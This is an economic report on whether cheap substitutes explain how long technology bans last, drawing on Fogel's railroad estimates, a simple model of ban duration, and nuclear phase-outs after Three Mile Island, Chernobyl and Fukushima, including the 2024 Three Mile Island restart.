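# Economic value, substitutes and how long restraint on a technology lasts

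## The claim, and how to measure what restraint costs

Governments and companies sometimes give up a technology that works. They ban it, declare a moratorium (a halt meant to be temporary), phase it out, or agree among themselves to hold off, most often after a disaster or in fear of one. The technologies have included nuclear reactors, pesticides and poison gas. In this report, restraint means any case in which people could build or use a technology but a rule or voluntary pause stops them. Restraint has lasted anywhere from a few years to generations.

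One economic explanation for the difference is that restraint lasts where people have a cheap substitute and fades where they don't. A cheap substitute is another way to get the same result that costs about as much and works about as well. The idea has gained interest because a serious attack by AI systems could bring calls to ban AI, which many people expect to be extremely valuable.

### The argument from substitutes

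The founders of Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate every job in the economy, have made a recent version of this claim. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that physical constraints and economic incentives largely fix the path of technology, so bans only delay it. Nuclear power, which nearly ended in the United States, is an apparent counterexample, but they say it was easy to constrain because it had "readily available substitutes that work about as well for nearly as cheap". Coal, oil, natural gas and hydropower could heat the same homes and run the same devices.

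Barnett and colleagues consider nuclear weapons the better test. Nothing else came within orders of magnitude of their power, and many countries built and stockpiled them despite international efforts to stop the spread. They conclude from the two cases that efforts to prevent a technology's development will fail whenever it gives its adopters a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage, though delay or regulation may be possible.

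Their other examples are weaker than the nuclear pair. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored the printing press in the 15th and 16th centuries and failed to contain Protestantism, but those rulers wanted to control what printers printed, not to do without printing. Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers defeated, was meant to keep the technology at home. The American controls on strong encryption in the 1990s fit better, and they collapsed within five years. Barnett and colleagues concede that human cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample", but they discount it because cloning would take many decades to give anyone a competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about one human generation.

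Arguments of this kind have a broader thesis behind them, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the technology completion conjecture in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). According to the version that the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg quotes in *Differential Technology Development*, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, so long as scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease. The conjecture does not involve substitutes and sets no date, so a ban that held for three hundred years and then failed would be consistent with it. Sandberg accepts that the conjecture could be true in the long run even if people can choose the order in which technologies arrive, and he thinks the order matters a great deal for safety.

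Almost nobody needs restraint to last forever, so the useful question is how long it lasts. Keller makes a similar point in *Water Above the Ocean*, while accepting much of the determinist case. Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream that runs down into a valley whatever people put in its way. Keller replies that the Amish still exist, and that much of the world's water sits in lakes and glaciers, some of it frozen for over a million years.

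The most damaging objection to the Mechanize essay is about logic. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, notices that its thesis narrows as it goes along, from the claim that technologies appear almost spontaneously once their prerequisites exist to the claim that this happens when they offer a decisive advantage. He calls the narrower version unfalsifiable. As he describes it, a technology that arrived early, as the Moon rockets did through a deliberate push, cannot have offered a decisive advantage, and one that people could have built and did not cannot have mattered much either. The technology's importance is then just read off from what happened to it. (Both sides have something to sell. The Mechanize essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers, and Drago co-founded a company that builds a different kind of AI.)

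Drago's example of the wheel shows how the trap works. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but moved their goods without carts. A determinist can say that carts would have been of little use to them, or that carts would have come eventually. The first answer is circular unless someone independently estimates how useful carts would have been to the Aztecs, and no evidence could disprove the second.

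The objection applies to judging a technology's value by its adoption, but the claim about substitutes can be tested with other measures of value. The remark about cloning partly escapes the objection, because anyone could have predicted that the payoff would be slow when a cloned child takes about twenty years to grow up. To make the claim testable, one has to measure a technology's value and its substitutes before knowing how the restraint turned out. The measurements should include the price and performance of the best alternative on the day the ban began, and what people at the time expected both to become. If the claim is right, restraint should last longer where it costs less economically. Expensive bans that hold for decades would count against it, and so would cheap ones that collapse early.

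The date of measurement matters because restraint changes prices. A country that gives up one technology buys more of another, which tends to make the substitute cheaper. Solar panels, which Sandberg describes as an intended substitute from the start, have fallen in price by about 20% with every doubling of the total number shipped. Drago stresses that subsidies sustained renewable energy through the years when it could not compete. Anyone who looks only at today's prices will see a cheap substitute and conclude that it led to the policy, which may have begun before the substitute was cheap.

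### What the railroads were worth

The annual cost of restraint is the value of using a technology minus the value of using its best substitute. The economic historian Robert Fogel estimated something very close to this for American railroads in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth* (1962). His measure, the "social saving", was the difference between what it cost to ship a given bundle of goods in 1890 and what it would have cost to ship the same goods between the same places without railroads.

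Fogel began by separating adoption from value, as Drago's objection requires. Around 1851 American boats carried six times as much freight as the railroads, and by 1889 the railroads carried five times as much as the boats. Even a tiny advantage can produce total adoption, so this shift did not prove historians' claim that the country could not have grown without trains. Suppose a Chicago wheat merchant makes nine cents a bushel, and a train saves him two cents on shipping. His profit rises by 22%, so he and every merchant like him will switch to rail. Fogel calculated that this switch would save the whole country just $3.3 million a year.

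The railroad's value therefore depended on what would have replaced it. Fogel looked at farm goods shipped from the Midwest to the East and South. Moving a ton of freight one mile cost less than a cent by rail and about twenty-five cents by wagon. Hauling 12.7 million tons of corn and wheat some nine hundred miles by wagon would have cost an extra $2.86 billion. Including livestock and road upkeep, the extra cost would have been roughly $4 billion, more than a third of gross national product.

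Then he brought in the boats. Every one of the large Midwestern markets stood on navigable water, and on freight charges alone water was actually cheaper than rail, by $38 million a year. Its drawbacks lay elsewhere, and Fogel priced them one at a time:

| Cost of using water that freight rates left out | Millions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Cargo lost on the way | 6 |
| Moving goods from one vessel to another | 16 |
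| Extra stocks to cover slow boats and five months of closed waterways | 48 |
| Wagons to reach cities away from the water | 20 |
| Public money spent on canals and rivers | 18 |

These come to $108 million. Subtracting the $38 million leaves a social saving of $70 million, about 0.6% of national product, which Fogel rounded up to "about 1 per cent". The entry for extra stocks accounts for slowness and winter ice, which earlier writers had treated as reasons why boats could never replace trains. Fogel estimated the interest and storage costs of keeping half a year's shipments in eastern warehouses instead. The same method works for many substitutes that people dismiss as inferior.

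Tim Leunig's survey *Social savings* (2010) defines the social saving from an innovation as the old cost per unit minus the new cost per unit, times the quantity people use after the innovation. If a million people get something for $8 that used to cost $10, the social saving is $2 million. Leunig reports that Fogel's later upper estimate for all American rail freight in 1890 was 4.7% of national product. Other historians estimated about 20 to 40% for Mexico and Brazil, which had few canals. The technology was much the same in all three countries, but Mexico and Brazil would have lost a several times larger share of national product by giving it up.

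The saving from railroads also varied within the United States. Leunig cites the historian Albert Fishlow's finding that the great trunk lines, despite their heavy traffic, accounted for only 8% of the total saving, because they tended to follow routes that already had good canals. The value lay in the lines that replaced wagons. A ban on railroads that exempted those lines would have sacrificed rather little of the saving, and the same reasoning applies to any technology that has good substitutes in most of its uses and none in a few.

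Social saving can be badly wrong in both directions. It overstates the loss when people would have used less of the service at the old price. Leunig calculates that for passenger trains in England and Wales in 1865, it was 4.5 times the standard economic measure of what travelers gained. It can also understate the loss. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, point out that many American manufacturers produced less than was efficient, for reasons such as difficulty in borrowing. Cheap transport led them to expand, and each extra dollar they spent on materials and labor brought in more than a dollar of revenue. Without railroads, the country would have lost that surplus too.

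They put this additional loss at 5.5% of national productivity in 1890, on top of a 2.7% loss from higher transport costs, a figure they take from Fogel. Their estimate assumes that the population would have been the same without railroads. If fewer people would have settled in the country, the loss rises to 27%. A technology that many industries depend on can therefore be worth far more than the difference in cost between it and its closest substitute.

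An early estimate can also mislead. Leunig reports that steam engines were worth only about 0.2% of British national income in 1800, when few were running, and he expects the figure would be much larger for a later date. A ban on steam in 1800 would have seemed to cost almost nothing, so a measure of the cost of restraint needs to include how fast the technology's value is growing as well as its starting level.

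### How long restraint lasts: an illustration

A small model shows how level and growth combine. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has fitted it to data. Let H be the danger that people perceive in a technology and C the cost of restraint, both in the same unit, say billions of dollars a year. Restraint lasts as long as H is greater than C. Suppose that after a disaster H starts at H0 and decays at a steady rate d, while C starts at C0 and grows at a steady rate g. Restraint ends at the time T when the two are equal:

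H0 · e^(−dT) = C0 · e^(gT)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

T = ln(H0/C0) / (d + g)

In every row below, the perceived danger starts at 100.

| Situation | C0 | d | g | T, in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good substitute, steady cost | 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 30 |
| Poor substitute, steady cost | 50 | 0.1 | 0 | 7 |
| Good substitute at first, technology improving fast | 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Poor substitute, technology improving fast | 50 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 |
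| Good substitute that keeps improving | 5 | 0.1 | −0.05 | 60 |

With d at 0.1 a year, fear halves about every seven years. A tenfold difference in cost is then the difference between a ban that lasts a generation and one that lasts just over two election cycles. Growth in the cost shortens a ban nearly as much. A ban that begins with an excellent substitute lasts only ten years if the forbidden technology's advantage over it grows by a fifth every year. The last row puts numbers on Drago's renewable energy example. Investing in a substitute can make g negative, and if the cost falls as fast as fear does, the restraint never ends.

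In the model, a worse disaster also prolongs restraint surprisingly little. Doubling H0 adds seven years if the cost is steady and a little over two if the cost grows at 0.2 a year.

The model's two most important simplifications are that fear decays and that restraint ends as soon as its cost exceeds the fear. In practice, a second accident can restore fear, and an agency that enforces a ban keeps the danger in view after the public has stopped thinking about it. If fear does not decay (d = 0) and the cost is steady, restraint in the model lasts forever at any C0 below 100. A ban may also survive for years after its cost has exceeded the fear, because somebody has to go to the trouble of repealing it.

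The other simplification is that a single party feels both H and C. In practice, the people who bear the cost of restraint may have no say in it. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that American railroads earned a social return of 48% a year on their capital, and that the railroads captured only 7% of that return. If whoever decides feels all of the danger but only 7% of the cost of 50 in the second row of the table, the effective cost is 3.5, and restraint lasts 34 years instead of seven.

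### Other reasons a ban might hold

Capture of value, the share of a technology's benefit that goes to whoever decides whether to use it, is thus a rival explanation to the availability of substitutes. A society may forgo a very useful technology, even one with no good substitute, because no company could profit from it and no official would get credit for it. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, a collection of case studies by the research group AI Impacts, defines its cases as those in which an actor could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect that actor. By this standard, a technology that would benefit only the public at large is not much of a temptation.

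Sandberg surveyed bans on technologies from margarine to blinding lasers, and his conditions for success depend more on enforcement. He says bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure or its use is obvious, when few people want it, and when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology in small, cheap places that are hard to monitor, when the incentives to get it are strong, and when many parties are involved. None of the bans he examined, he adds, was watertight.

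The cost of restraint is close to a measure of demand for the technology. Ease of detection is a separate factor, and it suggests a different explanation for some of the Mechanize cases. Barnett and colleagues take the collapse of American encryption controls as a sign that nobody can hold back a valuable technology. Sandberg attributes the collapse largely to the portability of algorithms and code and the growth of internet trade. Encryption was both valuable and easy to copy, so this case can't show which of the two mattered. Nuclear weapons separate the two factors somewhat better, because they are immensely valuable to a state but require rare materials that are very expensive to refine. If the substitute argument were a complete explanation, the difficulty of hiding that refining should have made little difference to how far the weapons spread.

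The number of decision-makers matters even when all of them mean well. Sandberg and others call this the unilateralist's curse. If any one actor can release a technology, the outcome depends on whoever underestimates the danger most. Suppose each of twenty laboratories has an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous project is safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 64%. With a single laboratory it is 5%, though the value of the technology and the quality of its substitutes are the same. In the United States, the authorities restricted online gambling through a narrow target, the payments. A 2006 law stopped banks and card companies from processing them, and although determined gamblers could get around it, Sandberg credits it with preventing the growth of a market aimed at Americans.

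Finally, people may lift a ban because they have learned that the danger was smaller than they feared. In the model this is also a fall in H and produces the same curve as forgetting, but it means something different. A society that drops a precaution after twenty years of reassuring data has not given in to economic pressure. The order of events helps distinguish new evidence from economic pressure. If scientists lowered their estimate of harm before the rules loosened, new evidence is the better explanation. If the rules loosened when fuel prices jumped or a rival moved ahead, while the estimate of harm stayed the same, the cost of restraint was probably the reason.

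## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

Nuclear power ought to be an easy case for the claim about substitutes, because a country that gives up its reactors can get the same electricity from coal or gas. Its net loss is the extra money it spends on other power, plus the harm that power does, minus the harm from the accidents and nuclear waste it avoids. Economists have estimated most of this for Germany and part of it for Japan. The United States is harder to assess, because utilities there may have stopped ordering reactors for reasons that had little to do with any accident.

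### What governments did

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after equipment failed and its operators made mistakes. The physical harm was slight. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) cites an average radiation dose for nearby residents smaller than what people get from natural sources in two days. President Carter was still asking for faster licensing of nuclear plants that March, but by April he wanted the country to use them only "as a last resort". No federal law banned new reactors, but American utilities did not begin another one until 2013, according to the country survey in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). The plants already running stayed open, and nuclear power still supplies about a fifth of the country's electricity.

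The Chernobyl disaster was far worse than the accident at Three Mile Island. On April 26, 1986, explosions tore open a reactor in Soviet Ukraine, and the fire released radioactive material for about nine days. Italy held a referendum in 1987 on three technical questions about nuclear power, and the anti-nuclear side won 70 to 80% of the vote on each. The country had shut all four of its nuclear plants by 1990. A government elected in 2008 called closing the plants a terrible mistake and began planning new reactors, but 94% of voters rejected the plan in a second referendum in 2011.

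That second vote came shortly after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, where a tsunami on March 11, 2011 knocked out the cooling at a coastal plant and three reactors melted down. Germany, which had argued about nuclear power since the 1970s, reacted within days. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had earlier negotiated a plan to close every reactor by 2022, and Angela Merkel's center-right government had then postponed the last closure to the 2030s. After Fukushima, an estimated 250,000 Germans protested. Merkel's government took eight of the seventeen reactors offline and by May had restored the 2022 deadline. The eight never reopened, and three more closed between 2015 and 2019.

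Japan's reactors stopped one after another, and by May 2012 none was running, although the country did not decide to give up nuclear power for good. Two reactors at the Ohi plant ran for about a year from that summer. No others ran until August 2015, when a reactor on the island of Kyushu restarted.

France instead expanded nuclear power. It had almost no oil, and after the oil crisis of 1973 its government announced, without public or parliamentary debate, a plan to generate most of the country's electricity from nuclear power. By 1985 it had 43 reactors, more than any other democracy except the United States. Protesters had much less success than in Germany, and nuclear plants came to produce about 70% of French electricity.

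### What Germany paid

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022), the most careful estimate, puts the social cost of the phase-out at €3 to €8 billion a year, or roughly 0.1 to 0.25% of German GDP. Most of that cost comes from deaths caused by air pollution from fossil fuels.

Germany's average wholesale electricity price fell from about $71 per megawatt-hour in 2010 to $42 in 2017. Coal got cheaper and renewable capacity more than doubled over the same period, so a simple comparison of the years before and after 2011 would make the reactor closures appear to have lowered prices. To isolate the effect of the phase-out, the economists collected hourly data on German power plants, demand, weather and fuel prices. They used machine learning to predict how much each plant would produce in each hour with the reactors closed and with them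 open. The difference between the two predictions is the estimated effect of the phase-out.

In their earlier working paper, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) give the average effect on each source of power:

| Source | Change in terawatt-hours a year |
|---|---|
| Nuclear | −53.2 |
| Hard coal | +28.5 |
| Net imports | +10.2 |
| Natural gas | +8.3 |
| Other sources, including lignite (brown coal) | about +6 |

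Germany remained a net exporter of electricity throughout, so the entry for imports largely means that it sold less to its neighbors.

The working paper estimated a higher total cost, $12 billion a year. Of this, $8.7 billion was the value of more than 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution, at $7.9 million per death. Another $1.8 billion was for climate damage from 36 million extra tons of carbon dioxide, and most of the rest was the higher cost of running coal and gas plants. The figure of 1,100 deaths is often cited alone, but it belongs with the higher estimate. When the economists instead used readings from pollution monitors near the power plants, they valued the deaths at $4.3 billion, which would be about 540 deaths a year at the same value per death.

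Renewables are the main reason to think even the lower figures might be too high. Germany responded to the closures by raising its 2020 target for renewable power from 30% to 35% of production. Without the phase-out, it might have built less wind and solar and burned more coal. Jarvis and colleagues regard 30 terawatt-hours a year by 2017 as an upper bound on the extra renewable power that resulted from the phase-out, which is a little over half of the nuclear power Germany lost.

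The benefits of the phase-out were much smaller than its costs. AI Impacts, drawing on the working paper, puts the savings from lower accident risk and less nuclear waste at $0.2 billion a year. In the published version, Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have had to significantly overestimate the danger of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile.

Yet more than 81% of German residents supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey. They had little reason to notice what it cost them. It raised wholesale prices by $1.80 per megawatt-hour, or 3.9%, and wholesale power made up only about a quarter of what a household paid for electricity. AI Impacts reports additional operating costs of $1.6 billion a year, or about $20 per resident. *Germany's Nuclear Phase Out*, an early survey of the effects by Kunz and Weigt, also described the impact on prices and supply as modest. The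 deaths were a much greater harm, but no family could know that a reactor closure had caused a relative's heart or lung disease.

The utilities had less reason to fight the closures because the four companies that owned the nuclear plants also owned many fossil-fuel plants. Operating profits from the nuclear plants fell by $1.6 billion a year, but profits from the fossil-fuel plants rose. The companies would also have had to pay a tax on nuclear fuel to keep the reactors open. In terms of the previous section's model, the people who decided felt most of the danger H and only a small part of the cost C.

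### What Japan paid

Japan lost more of its electricity than Germany and had to replace it faster. Nuclear power had supplied over 30% of Japan's electricity. To replace it, utilities ran old coal, gas and oil plants, many of which had been idle, on imported fuel. The share of electricity from fossil fuels rose from 62% to 88% in four years. Japan's economy ministry estimated the cost of replacing nuclear power at 3.1 trillion yen a year from 2011 to 2014, or 0.65% of national product. That share is several times Germany's and happens to be close to the 0.6% that Fogel calculated as the cost of moving Midwestern farm goods without railroads.

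The price of household electricity rose by 38% in the Tokyo region, 33% in Hokkaido and 29% in Kansai between January 2011 and December 2014. Not all of this was due to the reactor shutdown, because world oil prices were also high in those years. In Okinawa, which had no nuclear power, the price rose by 14%. The gap between Tokyo and Okinawa is probably a better guide to the effect of the shutdown than Tokyo's full increase.

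Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, used these regional differences to estimate how many people died because electricity became more expensive. Most Japanese homes use electric air conditioners for heating as well as cooling. The government regulated household electricity prices, so they jumped when it approved a utility's request to raise them, and they rose most where the utility had relied heavily on reactors. Neidell and colleagues estimated that a 10% price increase led households to use about 3% less electricity after a month or two. They also found that in 21 large cities, a day below freezing raised mortality by about 0.7% compared with mild weather, and that this effect was larger when electricity cost more.

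They conclude that higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths in those cities from 2011 to 2014. The cities contain 28% of Japan's population, and if the effect was the same elsewhere, the national total exceeded 4,500. For comparison, they cite a projection that radiation from Fukushima will eventually kill 130 people.

That comparison leaves out most of the deaths from the accident. In an earlier research brief, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) mention an estimated 1,232 deaths from the evacuation. Adding these to the radiation deaths gives 1,362, slightly more than the cold-weather deaths they estimated for the 21 cities. Their conclusion that the shutdown caused more deaths than the accident therefore depends on extending the result to the rest of the country, where winters, houses and heating differ. But they counted only deaths from the cold. Japan was also burning much more coal,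 oil and gas, and any deaths from the extra smoke would add to the shutdown's toll.

In Germany the phase-out added little to electricity bills but made the air dirtier. Japanese households paid much more for electricity and used less of it, which made the cost harder to overlook than in Germany.

### Chernobyl and the friends of coal

*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) uses yearly data on the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant to compare growth in each country's number of operating reactors before and after Chernobyl. Some versions of the comparison adjust for income per person or for the country's own long-run trend. After the accident, growth fell by 0.3 to 0.7 reactors per country per year. It fell by 0.7 to 1.2 in the 15 democracies, and by about 0.3 or not at all in the other countries.

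These numbers measure the change in construction well, but they are weaker evidence that Chernobyl caused it. The accident happened at the same time for every country, so there is no unaffected group for comparison, and anything else that slowed reactor building in the mid-1980s would look like an effect of the accident. Counting operating reactors adds to the problem, because the count rises when a utility finishes a plant, years after it decided to build one.

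The number of reactors in the United States kept climbing after Three Mile Island and leveled off only after Chernobyl because plants took years to build. Regulators issued no construction permits after 1979, and the plants that opened in the early and mid-1980s were the last of those that utilities had begun in the 1960s and 1970s. The count would therefore have leveled off around then even without the Chernobyl accident. *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, instead presents the leveling off as Chernobyl ending American construction.

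The more original part of the study examines who made use of the fear. After Chernobyl, but not before, the same member of Congress tended to vote against nuclear power more often when receiving more donations from fossil fuel companies. American newspapers that carried more fossil fuel advertising published more anti-nuclear articles. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power. They did not speak more often about other threats to public safety, so a general concern for safety is an unlikely explanation.

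A substitute makes a ban cheaper for the public, and it can also prolong restraint by giving the companies and workers who supply the substitute a reason to defend the ban. The economic claim leaves out this second effect. An earlier working paper on the same question, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, reports that the slowdown in democracies was greater where fossil fuel reserves were large. Countries may have given up reactors more readily when they had coal to burn, or coal companies may have had more influence in those countries. The finding supports the claim about substitutes but does not show which explanation is correct.

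Makarin and colleagues also estimate that the missing reactors led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide through air pollution, though they warn against taking the number literally. The estimate depends on attributing the whole decline to Chernobyl, which is doubtful for at least the United States. The researchers also found that democracies that built fewer new reactors kept old ones running past their planned retirement, and that those old reactors were more likely to have accidents.

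### Did Three Mile Island end American orders?

If American utilities would have stopped building reactors anyway, the United States is a poor example of restraint. Hultman and Koomey (2013) argue along these lines in *Three Mile Island*, and more fully in an earlier post on Koomey's website. Of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010, 40% came before the 1979 accident. Utilities placed their last order for a new reactor in 1978, and they eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

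The most important reason given is that demand for electricity grew more slowly. Until the early 1970s American electricity use grew by about 7% a year, doubling every ten years, and a utility could start a large plant confident that customers would need it. After the oil shocks growth fell to around 3%, a rate at which doubling takes 23 years, and utilities had already started too many plants. They normally aim for 15 to 20% more capacity than they need at the busiest hour, but the excess reached 35% in 1975 and stayed between 30 and 41% through 1984.

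Borrowing was also expensive. Interest rates peaked near 20% around 1980, and high rates hurt a nuclear plant more than most plants because nearly all of its cost comes before it sells any electricity. At 10% interest, a utility that borrows a dollar at the start of construction owes $1.61 after five years and $2.59 after ten. A 1978 law opened the market to independent power producers. Peter Bradford, a former member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, thinks this was decisive because investors now had to bear the risk of cost overruns that utilities had been able to pass on to their customers.

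Poberejsky and Gex disagree. They used synthetic control, a method that combines data from other countries to match US reactor building before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, then uses the same combination to estimate what the US would have built without the accident. They estimate that the country would have about 200 more reactors today. They also point out that utilities canceled 32 reactors during construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before the accident.

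The number of canceled projects is the better evidence. A utility that abandons a half-built plant loses what it has spent, so it must expect finishing the plant to be very expensive. New safety rules after the accident were one reason to expect that. But the estimate of 200 reactors is sound only if nothing else set the United States apart from the comparison countries after 1979, and the American glut of power plants and new electricity market probably did. Poberejsky and Gex themselves write that demand was growing too slowly for the planned expansion. Their later calculations, which add the effect of lost inventions, produce an American grid with nearly five times its present capacity, and there probably would not have been enough buyers for that much power.

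The dispute is easier to settle if one separates the reactors under construction in 1979 from those that utilities might have ordered later. Three Mile Island plausibly led to the cancellation of some reactors under construction, though no one knows how many of the 32 would have survived high interest rates and weak demand. New orders had already stopped before the accident, and the lack of them in the 1980s, at least, was mostly a market outcome. Regulation matters more in explaining why orders didn't resume once demand had caught up and interest rates had fallen.

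### How restraint changed the price

Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those from the 1960s and cost nine times as much, according to AI Impacts. Safety rules had been getting stricter since well before Three Mile Island. Regulators also changed them during construction, so builders had to redo finished work and pay interest meanwhile. The industry made this worse by starting many reactors with as little as a tenth of the design complete.

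Some of the expense had political causes. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) compares construction costs across American states and reports that nuclear plants, but not coal plants, cost more where politics was more environmentalist. Many leading environmentalists of the time preferred coal, at least as a "bridge fuel". If opponents can raise a technology's price through hearings, lawsuits and new rules, a utility that rejects it as too expensive is partly responding to restraint, even where building it is legal.

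This makes the cost of restraint harder to measure. At the prices American utilities faced, giving up new reactors cost them little or nothing. AI Impacts quotes estimates of $129 to $198 per megawatt-hour for power from a new nuclear plant and $44 to $73 for natural gas. But South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American cost. AI Impacts calculates that with Korean construction costs, nuclear power in the United States might be about $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal. Moving a fifth of the country's electricity from coal to nuclear would then save $16 billion a year, about 4% of what Americans spend on electricity.

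The saving compared with gas would be close to zero. The reactors would still prevent roughly 2,000 deaths a year if they replaced gas and 20,000 if they replaced coal. But a utility doesn't pay for those deaths, and cheap gas removed most of its financial reason to want reactors. Bradford (2013) lists abundant gas, the recession, better energy efficiency and rising cost estimates among the causes that defeated the Bush administration's attempt to revive nuclear construction with subsidies and easier licensing.

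Restraint probably also made reactors more expensive by keeping builders from improving. Crews and suppliers learn to avoid mistakes by building the same design repeatedly, and after thirty years without a new project most have retired or moved to other work. When American companies tried again, in Georgia, the expected cost of two reactors rose from $14 billion to $23 billion. Makarin and colleagues report that China has recently built reactors in four to six years for about $2 billion each. Poberejsky and Gex found a similar loss in research, with fewer valuable American patents on getting energy from nuclear reactions than their comparison predicts.

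Practice is only part of the explanation, however. France built dozens of reactors in a row, under a government that wanted them and without a serious accident, but Koomey and Hultman note that its costs rose too. An uninterrupted American program might have held costs down, as South Korea's did, or its costs might have risen like France's. A more cautious conclusion is that stopping removed the chance to learn, while gas and later solar and wind power kept getting cheaper. In the earlier model, this corresponds to a negative g, meaning that the cost of restraint shrinks over time. This helps explain why a halt that began with a glut of power plants lasted so long.

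Americans gave up the part of nuclear power that was easy to replace, which also fits the claim about substitutes. The country built no new reactors but kept nearly all of its existing ones running. An existing nuclear plant costs about $29 per megawatt-hour to operate, less than power from almost any new plant.

### Countries without coal

France seems to supply the other half of the proof. It lacked cheap fossil fuel, so it built reactors and kept building them after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Ukraine is a more striking example, because no country had more reason to fear reactors, and mass protests against nuclear power in 1989 were part of the movement against Soviet rule. Yet after independence Ukraine desperately needed energy, and according to The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown*, the poverty of the 1990s left people more worried about food than politics. When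 war later caused a coal shortage, nuclear power came to supply more than half of the country's electricity.

Italy doesn't fit so well, because it has little more coal and oil than France but voted against nuclear power twice, 24 years apart. The government that wanted to reverse the first vote put its cost at over €50 billion, which AI Impacts converts to about €1.8 billion a year. That government had reason to give a high figure, but even a fraction of it would be a substantial cost over so many years. Italy has relied on imported gas and on electricity from its neighbors, including power from French reactors. Importing nuclear power is an option only while a neighboring country keeps producing it.

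How the two countries decided may matter as much as their resources. In France, a few officials who worried about dependence on foreign oil chose nuclear power without consulting the public. In Italy, voters rejected it twice, each time soon after an accident, and paid the extra cost gradually through their electricity bills.

Germany and Japan make a somewhat better comparison, since both were reacting to Fukushima. Japan had suffered the accident and presumably had more to fear, but restraint cost it several times as much as it cost Germany as a share of national income, and Japan began restarting its reactors within about four years. Germany's phase-out was still on schedule at the end of 2021. This only modestly supports the idea that costlier restraint ends sooner, because the comparison covers just two countries and Japan had never decided on a permanent exit.

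The better-supported conclusion is that a society will put up with substantial expense and harm to keep a restraint in place. Germany and Italy kept to their decisions even though doing so cost billions of euros a year and, in Germany, probably caused hundreds of deaths a year. Coal, gas and imports met electricity demand at a price voters accepted. The German estimates come from years when coal was getting cheaper, and a harder test came in 2022, when Russia cut off much of Europe's gas.

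## The return to nuclear power since 2022

No major nuclear accident has happened since Fukushima in 2011, but since 2022 the alternatives to nuclear power have become more expensive and less dependable, so these years are close to an experiment on the claim about substitutes. If the claim is right, restraint should have weakened, most of all where the alternatives got worst. It did weaken in Japan, Belgium, Italy and Switzerland. But Germany, which had been the largest buyer of Russian gas, still closed its last reactors.

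### What made the substitutes worse

Russia supplied about 45% of the European Union's gas imports in 2021 and about 15% in 2023. The cuts raised the price of electricity as well as heating, because a wholesale market pays every producer the price of the most expensive plant it needs in a given hour, and that plant often burns gas. German wholesale electricity averaged about €30 per megawatt-hour in 2020, €97 in 2021 and €235 in 2022, then fell to €95 in 2023. European buyers replaced much of the Russian gas with liquefied gas that arrives by ship. Japan and Taiwan compete for the same cargoes, so they had to pay more too.

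In the United States, the change came from rising demand for electricity. Electricity use had barely grown for about fifteen years when technology companies began building data centers for AI, each of which may need hundreds of megawatts. The best substitute for an old reactor is much worse for these companies than for households, because the companies want power within a few years, at all hours and, in many cases, without carbon emissions. Wind and solar farms would need a great deal of storage to supply it constantly, and gas plants emit carbon.

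### The other reactor at Three Mile Island

The 1979 accident destroyed one of the two reactors on Three Mile Island. The other, unit 1, was shut down for refueling at the time and restarted in 1985. Its owner closed it in September 2019, with fifteen years left on its license. By then cheap shale gas had pushed wholesale electricity in the region down to about $27 per megawatt-hour. The average American reactor costs about $29 per megawatt-hour to run, and a plant with one reactor usually costs more because it spreads the cost of guards and engineers over less output.

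In September 2024 Constellation, the current owner, announced that it would restart the reactor and sell the power to Microsoft for 20 years. The companies did not disclose the price, but analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated it at $110 to $115 per megawatt-hour. Industrial Info Resources' *Constellation's Deal with Google to Boost Nuclear Capacity* puts spending on the restart at about $1.6 billion.

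A rough calculation shows why the owner changed course. An 835-megawatt reactor running 90% of the time produces about 6.6 million megawatt-hours a year. That output would bring in around $180 million at the 2019 price, slightly less than an average reactor costs to run, and more than $700 million at $110 a megawatt-hour. The difference would cover the $1.6 billion in about three years, before interest and taxes.

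The restart is ahead of schedule. *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026), from the industry news service World Nuclear News, reports that federal agencies found no significant environmental impact in September and that Constellation expects to deliver power in 2027. Regulators also let the company transfer 760 megawatts of grid connection rights from a plant in Philadelphia, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). The restart still needed several license approvals in September. A 20-year contract starting in 2027 would run well past April 2034, when the old license expires, so the deal depends on an extension. Constellation plans to seek one to 2054.

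The decision to restart unit 1 at Three Mile Island is strong evidence of what a reactor is worth, because no American site has a worse reputation and local people are still worried. The Express' *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses* (2026) reports that federal regulators were still answering concerns about emergency planning at a public meeting in July 2026. The restart is much weaker evidence about how long bans last, because unit 1 was never banned, and its owner both closed it and decided to reopen it for commercial reasons.

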